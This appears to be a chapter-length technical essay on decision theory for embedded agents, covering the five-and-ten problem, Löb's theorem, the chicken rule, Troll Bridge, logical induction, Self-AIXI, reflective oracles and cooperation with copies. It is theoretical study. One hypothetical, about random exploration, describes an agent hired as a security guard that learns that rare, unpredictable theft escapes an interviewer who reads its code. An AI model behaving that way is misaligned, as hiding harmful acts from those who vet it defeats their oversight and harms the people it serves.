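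### Knowing the answer before comparing the options

An ideal Bayesian reasoner gives probability 1 to every logical truth. A deterministic program's output follows logically from its code and input, so an ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own code and input is certain what it will do. It gives its other options probability 0, and calculating their expected value with EDT's formula would mean dividing by zero. Demski and Garrabrant add that a more realistic program, which can't deduce every logical truth, may still deduce its own action and have the same problem.

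An agent that is slightly unsure of its act can assign a value to options it is unlikely to take, but that value can be wrong. Soares and Fallenstein show this with an agent that will take its best option only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Suppose a program must choose between a left path worth $5 and a right path worth $10, and is almost certain that it will go left. It would go right only if radiation had damaged it, in which case it would also do $100 worth of harm. Its expected payoff is therefore 10 − 100 = −$90 conditional on going right and about $5 conditional on going left, so it goes left. These figures are accurate because only damaged copies of the program go right, but undamaged copies go left only because they rely on these figures.

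In this case the conditional credences reflect what could cause the program to go right, instead of what would happen if it did. CDT avoids the mistake by holding fixed the tiny credence that the circuits are damaged, which makes the right-hand path worth almost $10. To use CDT, however, the program needs a causal model that contains its act as a single item, so that it can cut the links between the act and its causes and set the act to "left" or "right". Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate model of a program contains transistors, with no single item for the act. Treating the act as one item can also leave out important information. For example, an agent that might overheat needs to know which acts take more computation to choose.

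### The five-and-ten problem

A program that reasons by proof can reach a bad decision in an even simpler case. It can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent and the universe as two programs that have access to each other's code:

- The universe runs the agent and pays whatever amount the agent returns.
- The agent spends some time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
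- If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the 5.
- Otherwise it takes the 10.

This looks safe, because it is easy to prove that the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 10. But if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the 5, because it finds a proof of this statement, which we can call S:

"If I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0."

The proof depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express claims about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P. Writing □X for "X is provable", the theorem is

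□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb's theorem is surprising because most people would expect a system to be able to prove that its own proofs are reliable. *Math for AI safety* (2026) emphasizes that the theorem's assumption concerns what the system can prove about itself, not what we believe about it from outside. We may be confident that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, but Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can prove P. If P is a contradiction, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a system which proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction. Löb's theorem also limits what a system can prove about the reliability of a successor with the same axioms.

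To prove the theorem, logicians construct a statement L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". The system can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Checking a proof is mechanical, so it is also provable that L is provable.
2. L and "L is provable" together imply P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
3. By assumption, if P is provable, P is true. So if L is provable, P is true.
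4. Step 3 is equivalent to L, so the system has just proved L. It can therefore also prove that L is provable, and by step 3 it can prove P.

The same theorem makes S provable in the five-and-ten problem:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S that the agent has time to find.
2. The agent finds it and takes the 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the 10. In classical logic, a statement "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
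5. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this by following steps 1 to 4, since it has the code of both programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Because the agent has limited time, step 6 needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Following work by Andrew Critch in 2019, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version that applies once the length limit is high enough.

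Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. S is true and the agent correctly predicts that it will get $5, so it hasn't made a logical error. More thinking wouldn't help it.

This example is admittedly a slight cheat, because the agent takes the 5 whenever it finds a proof that favors the 5. Suppose instead that the agent looks for short proofs first and acts on the first one it finds that favors either option. It then takes the 10, because the true payoffs are very easy to prove in such a simple universe. But if the universe is a more complicated program with exactly the same payoffs, those payoffs take longer to prove, while spurious proofs can stay short, so the agent may find a spurious proof first.

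Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma by cooperating if it can prove that the other player will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because if there is a proof that they both cooperate, then they both do, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* reaches the same result for copies of a program that searches only for proofs up to a certain length. A self-fulfilling conclusion is therefore not always a mistake, but S is one because it becomes true by leading the agent to reject the better option.

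A reader of *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that the problem arises only because the agent uses the "if" of logic instead of the "if" in "what would happen if". This explains how the second half of S can be true, but it doesn't explain how the agent should reason about what would happen if it took the 10. Given its code, the program can't take the 10, so it would have to reason about something logically impossible, like what would follow if 7 were even.

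People can answer the question from outside by imagining a different program in the agent's place and checking how much that program would get. The agent itself has to work out which part of the world to replace. People also seem to make such choices well enough themselves. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, someone who knows she will take the $10 may think that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This prediction is silly but harmless, because she still takes the $10.

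### A learner with the same false belief

An agent that learns from experience can also get stuck choosing the 5. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. The statements include unproved conjectures and claims about the outputs of long computations and the algorithm's own probabilities.

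We can picture the algorithm as a betting market. A ticket for each statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the ticket's price is the statement's probability. A separate process gradually proves more statements and settles the bets on them. The traders are programs that buy and sell tickets according to rules. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, suppose every third program on a long list returns 5. A trader could keep making money from this pattern unless the prices came to reflect it. A logical inductor therefore learns the pattern, and can predict what the later programs will return before anyone has run them.

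Garrabrant has shown how an agent that relies on a logical inductor can keep taking the 5 in the five-and-ten problem. The agent faces a new version of the problem every day and takes the bill with the higher expected payoff conditional on taking it. Suppose one trader in the inductor's market starts with most of the money. Each day it bets that the agent will get about 5 if it takes the 5, and almost nothing if it takes the 10. The agent relies on the resulting prices and takes the 5. The trader was right about the 5, and it gets back the money it bet on the 10 because the agent didn't take the 10. It has lost nothing, so it can make the same bets the next day, and the other traders have too little money to change the prices.

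This is a worst case in which Garrabrant chose the richest trader to cause trouble, so it doesn't show that a typical logical inductor would behave this way. In such a simple world, the agent could avoid the mistake by proving what each bill pays and giving probability 1 to everything it has proved. The example is more worrying for an agent that can't prove what its options would yield and has to learn from experience, because it never learns about options it doesn't take.

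### Playing chicken with the universe

One remedy for spurious proofs is the chicken rule. Before comparing its options, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take one of them. If it finds such a proof, it takes that option immediately. If the agent's axioms are consistent, it will never find one.

Suppose the agent follows the chicken rule and otherwise takes the option with the highest payoff it can prove. The earlier argument for S then fails at step 2. If S is provable, the agent takes the 5 unless it also finds a proof that it won't take the 10. If it found one, it would take the 10 and get 10, so S would be false. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that its own axioms are consistent, which Gödel's theorem prevents. It can still prove that the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 10. If it could also prove that the 10 pays 0, the contradiction would let it prove that it doesn't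 take the 10, and the chicken rule would then make it take the 10. Either way, the agent takes the 10.

The rule also stops the agent from becoming certain that it will reject an option. On Levi's argument, that certainty would leave it with only one option. But some people find the rule incoherent. In the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), a post by abramdemski and Garrabrant, one reader says that an agent that sees its algorithm leads to the $10 should stop there, because anything that took the $5 would be a different agent. Vladimir Nesov replies that the agent might instead find that its algorithm leads to the $5. A programmer can write any response to such a finding, including taking the other bill. If the program would respond that way, the finding can't be correct, so the situation never arises.

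In the same discussion, Garrabrant points out that the rule may fail if the agent's search for proofs is patchy. Such an agent might fail to prove "I take the 5" but still prove "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2". The chicken rule would not apply, and the agent could use the longer statement to complete the argument for S.

An agent can also have strong evidence about its choice that isn't a proof. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it, and whose brain scans show that it will choose the 5. A rule about proofs would have to be rewritten in terms of probabilities to cover this kind of evidence.

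### Rare acts and random acts

In the probabilistic version of the chicken rule, the agent takes an option whenever its credence that it will do so falls below a small number ε. This solves the learner's problem because an agent that becomes too sure it will take the 5 takes the 10 instead. The rich trader then loses its bet, and the agent learns what the 10 pays. In the long run, the agent takes the 10 in all but about a fraction ε of cases.

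Garrabrant objects that these exceptions can be disastrous. If ε is 1%, an agent that makes a thousand decisions will deliberately choose a bad option about ten times, and one of those options might be to shut itself off permanently.

He also objects that the results of taking an option as a rare exception may differ from the results of taking it regularly. Suppose the agent gets the bill it takes, plus $100 multiplied by its own credence, just before choosing, that it would take the 5:

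| Credence that it will take the 5 | Payoff if it takes the 5 | Payoff if it takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

Each time the agent makes an exception, it finds that the 10 pays $5 more, so it learns to take the 10 almost every time. It usually gets $11, whereas an agent that almost always took the 5 would usually get $104. This is a kind of Newcomb's problem in which the agent is its own predictor. Two-boxers will think the agent is right to take the 10, because its credence is already fixed when it chooses and the 10 then pays $5 more. But a programmer who wanted the agent to make as much money as possible would prefer one that took the 5.

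Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example about random exploration, in which the agent takes each option with some small probability. An agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only rarely and at random, the interviewer may fail to predict the theft, or may see no reason to punish a one-off anomaly. The agent then learns that stealing benefits it. But if it stole routinely, the interviewer would see this in its code and not hire it.

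Exploration also works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent this is the probabilistic chicken rule described earlier, which makes the agent take a different option whenever it is too sure of its choice.

To reduce the danger, Garrabrant suggests that an agent with a source of randomness could almost never explore, and instead learn by simulating worlds in which the random numbers came out differently and it did explore. It could then see what would happen if it shut itself off, without having to shut itself off. He points out that this works only if nothing in the environment, such as another agent, is also learning from those simulated worlds.

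A reader of the same post asked whether the agent could avoid exploration by giving each option an infinitely small chance. The option would never come up, but the agent would no longer have to divide by zero. Garrabrant replied that uncertainty without real exploration would be unjustified. He added an example where ignoring proofs about its own act doesn't help the agent, because it can prove the same things about a twin with the same code. Each of them takes a 5 or a 10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent ignores proofs about its own act because there is always a tiny chance that it will do something else. But it can prove through Löb's theorem that its twin takes the 5, so taking the 10 seems to earn nothing. It can also prove that they always match, which favors the 10. If it takes the 5 whenever its proofs conflict, the twin does the same, which completes the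 argument that the twin takes the 5.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule can itself lead to a mistaken proof. Demski has discussed a problem called Troll Bridge, which is based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or go through a stream, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a stupid reason. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, 0 for taking the stream, and −10 for being on the bridge when it explodes.

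The agent gives probability 1 to anything provable and follows these rules:

- If its credence that it will cross is 0, it crosses.
- If its credence that it won't cross is 0, it doesn't cross.
- Otherwise it takes the option with the higher expected utility, and if they are equal, it doesn't cross.

The first two rules are the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first one. If its axioms are consistent, this never happens, so the agent could cross safely and get 10. But the agent can reason about the statement "if I cross, I get −10", which we can call X:

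1. Suppose X is provable. The agent is then certain that X is true.
2. Suppose it crosses anyway. Crossing has an expected utility of −10 and not crossing is worth 0, so it can't have crossed because crossing looked better. It must have crossed because its credence that it would cross was 0.
3. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.

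The agent is therefore certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, and it takes the stream. The same proof would work if the explosion were worth −0.000001 instead of −10, and the agent would then give up 10 to avoid a trivial loss. So although it can't prove that its axioms are consistent, it isn't weighing a small risk of inconsistency against the large benefit of crossing.

Demski compares this with the smoking lesion, with inconsistent axioms in place of the lesion. In both problems the agent rejects an act because doing it would be a sign that something is wrong with the agent. He thinks an agent should work out an act's consequences without assuming that only a crazy agent would do it. For example, a chess player who assumed she would make a certain move only if she were crazy would expect to play the rest of the game badly, and so might reject an excellent move.

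Exploration doesn't clearly solve the problem, because the troll can treat random exploration as another stupid reason for crossing. In *passing troll bridge*, crossing successfully is worth 1, an explosion is worth 0 and staying put is worth 0.5. Demski had claimed that in such a case an agent using logical induction might cross safely for a long time, but would eventually find the Löbian proof and never cross again. *passing troll bridge* describes his proof of this claim as "rather sketchy" and reports that the agent may be able to cross.

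Whether the agent crosses depends largely on how the inductor responds to proofs. In a standard logical inductor, once X has been proved, traders can make a riskless profit by betting on X, which pushes its probability up to 1. An inductor that responds more loosely to proofs might let the agent keep crossing. A simple learning program that doesn't use logic can also cross every time if it starts out optimistic about crossing.

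Demski later proposed a more general answer in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). He suggests that an agent's beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently can be subjective, like its credences, and need only meet a few coherence conditions. An agent that has proved X could then still expect crossing to go well, so the proof wouldn't stop it from crossing. But unless the coherence conditions rule it out, an agent choosing between the two bills could also expect to get nothing if it took the 10, take the 5, and never find out that it was wrong.

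Another proposal, *asymptotic decision theory*, deals with this danger by making the agent optimistic. As *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* explains, the agent considers many models of how its choices affect what happens and discards those that don't fit its experience. It then acts on the remaining model that predicts the highest score. If the result is disappointing, the agent becomes more likely to discard that model. An option that looks worse than it is therefore shouldn't stay neglected forever. However, the agent may get several bad results before it discards a model that predicts too high a score, and a single bad result could destroy the agent.

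*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) returns to the problem of dividing by zero. When an agent considers an act its policy assigns zero probability, it concludes that it must be in a different universe from the one it had assumed. The value of the act then depends on which other universes its prior makes likely. This defines a value where the ratio was undefined, but according to the paper, it requires further assumptions. If the agent's prior mostly contains universes in which only damaged agents take the 10, the agent will make the same mistake as the program on the two paths.

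### Does uncertainty protect the agent?

The chicken rule and exploration both prevent an agent from being certain what it will do. *Logical Uncertainty and Functional Decision Theory* (swordsintoploughshares, 2018) argues that uncertainty about one's own decision is good for an agent and even necessary. The post calls one agent autonomous with respect to another if the second can't predict the first. People are autonomous with respect to themselves, and the post argues that artificial agents should be too.

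An agent that can predict itself may be certain that it will take the 5, and take it, or be certain that it will take the 10, and take that. Either belief is consistent with the action that follows, so consistency doesn't determine which belief the agent should have. The post raises the same worry about reflective oracles, which are idealized devices for predicting programs that themselves use the device. An agent that follows Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory avoids the problem by considering what would follow if its decision procedure returned each possible answer, then picking the best one. It doesn't know which answer it will pick until it has compared them.

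An agent that compared the bills before accepting any forecast about itself would also be harder to manipulate, which is a good argument for that order. Demski and Garrabrant observe that if an agent would fulfil any of several forecasts about itself, a powerful predictor can control the agent by choosing which one to tell it. For example, the predictor could make the agent take the 5 by announcing that the agent will take it. Comparing the bills first also fits Liu and Price's view that a deciding agent learns what it will do by deciding, not from evidence.

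In a comment on the post, Chris_Leong doubts that self-knowledge is harmful and asks why the agent can't throw away the useless information, as it can in other situations. Garrabrant's examples suggest that this is difficult. An agent that threw away "I take the 5" might still have "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", or a proof about its twin, and would have to recognize that these contain the same information. This is also a difficulty for the protective view, because if the agent has to stay uncertain about its own act, someone has to specify what else it must stay uncertain about.

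Uncertainty alone doesn't protect an agent either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof within that 95%. The chicken rule keeps the agent at Troll Bridge from ruling out either option before it decides, but the agent still wrongly refuses to cross. A defender of the post could reply that an agent's uncertainty should come from unfinished thinking, not from a rule or random noise. The post does distinguish functional decision theory's "thoughtful and reflective" uncertainty from the "dumb, blind randomness" of the chicken rule. That reply is reasonable, but it attributes much of the protection to the thinking rather than to the uncertainty.

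An agent can also choose well while certain of what it will do. The person who knows she will take the $10 still takes it, and Hieronymi's woman can be certain that she will adopt a child without deciding any worse. These people aren't programs searching for proofs about their own code, but they show that knowing what one will do isn't always harmful. This knowledge causes trouble when an agent uses it to work out what its other options are worth.

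Schwarz notes that functional decision theory asks the agent to suppose something mathematically impossible, that a function which returns one answer returns another. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes on such a supposition, which they describe as the theory's main open question. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which isn't impossible in the same way.

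Uncertainty does seem useful here. An agent that hasn't worked out what its code will return can give some credence to being each kind of agent and compare what it expects in each case. An ideal Bayesian that knew its code would already have ruled out all but one kind. But the comparison can still go wrong. The program on the two paths gave some credence to going right, and it went left because of what it expected to happen if it took the right path.

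## Agents that learn a model of their own policy

The program in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong because it proves things about its own action. An agent can also learn about itself from experience, just as it learns about the rest of the world. It then has a self-model, a probabilistic model of its own policy. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every history of actions and observations.

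One reason to build such agents is that planning takes a lot of computation. To judge a move, a chess program could search through all the ways it might continue, or it could predict how it will continue and examine only that line of play. Another reason is that an agent may have to predict other agents that are trying to predict it, which requires working out what they expect it to do. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, add that a machine that has to check and repair itself without help, such as a space probe far from Earth, needs an accurate model of its own workings.

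### An ideal learner outside its world

Much of this work starts from AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI doesn't know what environment it is in, so it begins with some credence in every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives more credence to simpler environments. An environment whose shortest description is K bits long gets a weight of 2^−K, which is about a thousandth for 10 bits and a millionth for 20. AIXI updates these credences by Bayes' rule after each percept, and always takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward.

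If the true environment is on the list, AIXI's predictions quickly become accurate. Its total expected prediction error over its lifetime is at most K bits.

However, AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment, so it has credences about how the environment will respond to its actions but none about which actions it will take. AIXI is also uncomputable, and it considers only computable environments, so none of them contains another AIXI. If two AIXI agents meet, each is in an environment to which it gave no credence, and neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

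### Choosing by predicting one's later choices

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant called Self-AIXI, which has credences about its own policy as well as about its environment. Its self-model, ζ, is an average of all the policies on its list, weighted by its credence in each. Its environment model, ξ, is a similar average of environments. After a history h, it takes the action a with the highest value of

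Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [r(e) + V(h, a, e)],

where the sum runs over the possible percepts e, and r(e) is the reward that comes with e. V(h, a, e) is the total reward it expects after that if its own later actions follow ζ. (The full formula also discounts later rewards.) So the agent chooses its present action and predicts all the others. AIXI would use the value of the best later actions instead. Self-AIXI resembles a sophisticated chooser, but it learns what it will do later by watching itself.

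Suppose a Self-AIXI agent is in Professor Procrastinate's position. Declining to review the paper is worth 5, accepting and writing the review 10, and accepting without writing it 0. The agent's self-model contains only two policies:

| Policy | Credence | Chance of accepting | Chance of writing after accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Lazy | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

To calculate the value of accepting, the agent supposes that it accepts, which is evidence that it is diligent. Its credence in the diligent policy rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86. Accepting is therefore worth about 8.6, so the agent accepts.

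The equation that Catt and colleagues printed gives a different answer because it uses the agent's credences from before the action. The agent would put its chance of writing at 0.4 and the value of accepting at 4, so it would decline. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues corrected the definition in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). They think Catt and colleagues probably didn't intend the printed equation, since it conflicts with the rest of the paper it appeared in. That equation would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal decision theorist for one step, because the agent wouldn't treat the act it is considering as evidence about the acts that follow.

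Both 0.86 and 0.4 are poor forecasts. Once the agent has accepted, its only remaining choice is whether to write, which yields 10, or not write, which yields 0, so it is certain to write. AIXI would have valued accepting at 10 from the start. Self-AIXI undervalues it because neither policy in its self-model is the one it follows.

A more pessimistic agent would do worse. If its credence in the diligent policy were only 0.05, supposing that it accepted would raise this to 0.32. Accepting would then be worth 3.2, so it would decline. If the same choice came up every week, it would decline every time and never find out that it would have written the review. Experience with other tasks might help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the agent's history contains many actions chosen with this formula, so a good self-model can detect the pattern and predict that the agent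 will keep choosing this way.

### Why the self-model must include the agent's own policy

An agent's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced this condition in 1993 for players who learn about one another during a repeated game. With such a prior, a learner's predictions eventually become almost as good as those of someone who knew the truth all along.

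A very small grain is enough. Suppose the agent in the example gives a credence of 0.001 to a third policy, which always accepts and always writes. Each time the agent accepts and writes, the odds of this policy relative to the diligent one grow by a factor of 1/0.9, because that outcome has a probability of 1 under the third policy and 0.9 under the diligent one. After a hundred reviews, the agent is about 99% confident that it follows the third policy. If the third policy hadn't been among the agent's hypotheses, no amount of experience would have given the agent any credence in it.

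An engineer can't simply add the agent's policy to the list, though. The agent uses its self-model to choose, so its policy depends on what is on the list. Adding a policy may change how the agent behaves, and the engineer would then have to add the new policy, and so on. The same problem arises with two agents, because adding the first agent's policy to the second's list may change what the second does, which may change what the first does in response. The engineer needs a list that already contains the policies of the agents that use it.

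Kalai and Lehrer gave an example of such a list. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma without end, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some round, or forever, but will defect for good as soon as anyone defects. A player who is fairly sure that the other will start defecting in round 10 may do best to start in round 9. This plan is also on the list, and so is the best response to any other beliefs about these strategies. But the example covers only one game and a narrow set of strategies. A list of all possible strategies would be too long, because no prior can give a positive probability to each of uncountably many strategies.

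### Programs that can ask about themselves

Wyeth and colleagues build a much larger list with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that gives programs answers they couldn't compute themselves. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A program can query the oracle about whether the probability that some program outputs A on a given input is greater than some number p. That program may use the same oracle, and it may even be the program making the query. The oracle returns yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may return a random answer.

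The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program that behaves like Askell's rebel Bob asks the oracle whether its own output is more likely than not to be A, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if the answer is no. If the oracle says yes with probability 0.7, the program outputs A with probability 0.3, so the oracle should always say no. If the oracle says yes with probability 0.3, the program outputs A with probability 0.7, so the oracle should always say yes. The only consistent probability is 0.5, because the program then outputs A half the time and the oracle may answer at random.

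A program can use the oracle to measure the probability that another program gives a certain output. It first asks whether the probability is above 0.5, then whether it is above 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability down to about a thousandth. The first program doesn't have to run the other one, so two programs can predict each other without an endless chain of simulations. The oracle also handles programs that may never finish. If a program outputs A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle divides the remaining 0.2 between A and B in some way.

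A fixed-point theorem proves that reflective oracles exist, much as one proves that deliberation always has an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues consider the list of all policies that a program with access to one such oracle can compute. They prove that this list includes a mixture that gives weight to every policy on it, and a best policy for an agent who predicts other agents with that mixture. When players with these beliefs repeat a known game forever, they eventually behave almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. For example, in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, players who care mostly about the current round learn to show each side about half the time.

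### What the proofs establish about Self-AIXI

Catt and colleagues assumed a grain of truth, meaning that Self-AIXI's self-model includes its own policy. They showed that under this and some other conditions, Self-AIXI would come to choose as well as AIXI, but they didn't construct a list of policies that meets the assumption. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the oracle's list meets it, because the list contains at least one policy that satisfies the Self-AIXI formula. That policy may have to choose at random between equally good actions. In their Theorem 30, the agent's environment model makes predictions that a program can calculate to any accuracy without an oracle. In Theorem 31, the environment may use the same oracle as the agent, so it can contain other agents of this kind.

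So the agent can learn to predict its own actions. We don't yet know whether it also learns to act as well as AIXI, because Catt and colleagues' result requires a further condition, which they call being "reasonable off-policy". Wyeth and colleagues describe this condition as technical and slightly unnatural, and note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

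The agent that always declines shows why a grain of truth isn't enough. Its self-model may contain both its true policy, which is to decline but to write the review if it ever accepts, and a policy that differs only in not writing the review. Both predict that the agent will decline, so its behavior never gives evidence for one over the other. The agent can correctly become certain that it will decline every week and still be wrong about whether it would write the review if it accepted.

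### Beliefs about universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI still separates itself from its environment, in that its percepts change only its credences about environments and its actions change only its credences about policies. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which the paper calls embedded Bayesian agents, have a single set of credences about what it calls universes. A universe gives probabilities for the whole history of the agent's actions and percepts. The agent updates on both, so it can learn about its environment from its own actions and about itself from its percepts.

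This matters most when the world contains similar agents. Suppose an agent is about to play a single game with another and divides its credence among four universes:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| The agent defects | 0.05 | 0.45 |

It thinks each of them is as likely to cooperate as to defect. If its beliefs about itself and the other agent were independent, each universe would have a credence of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The paper measures the difference with

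S = log [w(universe) / (w(policy) × w(environment))],

where w is the agent's credence. For the universe in which both cooperate, S is log₂ (0.45 / 0.25), or about 0.85 bits. The average over all four universes is about 0.53 bits. The paper calls this quantity the degree of functional similarity. When it is zero for every universe, an embedded agent behaves exactly like one with separate beliefs.

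An agent can have such beliefs without a special assumption about copies. Describing two agents that run unrelated 1,000-bit programs takes about 2,000 bits, but describing an agent and its copy takes little more than 1,000, because the description needs the program only once. A prior like AIXI's, which favors short descriptions, therefore favors universes with similar agents. The paper proves that with such a prior the average similarity is always above zero.

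The case for joining the credences is weaker on accuracy. With the figures in the table, the upper bound on the agent's total prediction error in a matching universe is about 1.2 bits with joint credences and 2 bits with separate ones. In a universe where the two agents differ, the bound is 4.3 bits with joint credences and still 2 bits with separate ones. The paper also proves that joint credences predict at least as well on average, but this average weights each universe by the agent's own prior. The result therefore doesn't support joint credences for someone who doubts that similar agents are as common as the prior implies.

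The ideal embedded agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, using the probability of each percept given the history and the action. It doesn't use its self-model to plan. A more practical version, such as Self-AIXI, plans one step ahead and relies on its self-model for later steps. If it instead plans five steps ahead, its self-model gradually learns to predict the results of that planning. Planning five steps on top of those predictions amounts to planning ten, and the effective planning depth keeps growing.

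This works only if every action keeps a positive probability, since otherwise the agent would have to divide by zero. Including one universe in which everything happens at random ensures this, but it is a doubtful remedy. If an action is extremely unlikely in every other universe, an agent that considers that action may conclude that it is in the random universe. It would then expect its later actions to be random too, and could make the same mistake as Demski's chess player.

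Joint credences don't guarantee a grain of truth either. In 2025 Wyeth and Hutter described joint AIXI, an agent that predicts its actions and percepts together using hypotheses like AIXI's. No program can compute this agent's behavior, so its hypotheses don't include that behavior, and it fails to learn some sequences. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* solves this problem with either a reflective oracle or an alternative it introduces, the reflective universal inductor. This inductor can make consistent predictions about programs that use it.

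### Playing against a copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. Each player cares only about its own score:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 5 | 1 |

If the agent is certain that they will choose alike, then for EDT cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. More generally, let m be its credence that the other player will match its choice, whichever choice it makes. By EDT's formula,

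- cooperating is worth 3 × m + 0 × (1 − m) = 3m
- defecting is worth 1 × m + 5 × (1 − m) = 5 − 4m

Cooperating is better when 7m is greater than 5, so when m exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. With the credences in the table of universes, m is 0.9. Cooperating is then worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. (The version in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which put the threshold at 3/4.)

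Suppose the agent has credence s that the other player is a copy, and thinks that a player who isn't a copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Then m = s + (1 − s)/2, which exceeds 5/7 when s exceeds 3/7. So the agent could cooperate even if it thought the other player was slightly more likely to be a stranger than a copy.

But the proof about short descriptions shows only that the average similarity is above zero, which isn't enough to guarantee cooperation in this game. If the agent thinks each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the threshold of 5/7 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.14 bits. An agent whose prior gave a similarity of 0.05 bits would satisfy the theorem and still defect.

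### When one's own act is not evidence

A causal decision theorist can accept all the credences in the table and still defect. Everitt and colleagues show where the two theories part by supposing that the world has a hidden state, such as which program the players share. The hidden state can influence both the agent's action and its percept. If s is the hidden state, a the action and e the percept, the two theories calculate the probability of the percept as follows:

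- EDT: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)
- CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s)

The sums run over the possible hidden states s. The notation "do(a)" means that we set the action to a from outside, ignoring its usual causes. Since the action doesn't cause the hidden state, the causal agent uses the credence in s that it had before considering the action.

In the twin game, the causal agent therefore gives the other player a 0.5 chance of cooperating, whichever action it is considering. Its expected payoff is 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects. The agent treats its own action as evidence only after taking it, when the action is part of its history like any other past event. Once it has defected, it becomes 90% confident that the other player has defected too.

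A good self-model wouldn't change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent has seen itself cooperate in many similar games and is nearly certain that it will do so again. It then expects its copy to cooperate, so cooperating is worth almost 3 and defecting almost 5. Defecting is better by 1 + c for any credence c that the copy will cooperate. An agent cooperates with its copy because it treats the act it is considering as evidence of what the copy will do, and predicting its own choice is not enough for that.

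*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts EDT because it makes new forms of cooperation possible and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily calculate the effects of an intervention. Neither reason is likely to convince a two-boxer. The first counts the agents' higher scores in EDT's favor, just as one-boxers count the million dollars they win in Newcomb's problem in favor of one-boxing, and the second concerns which formula is easier for an engineer to use.

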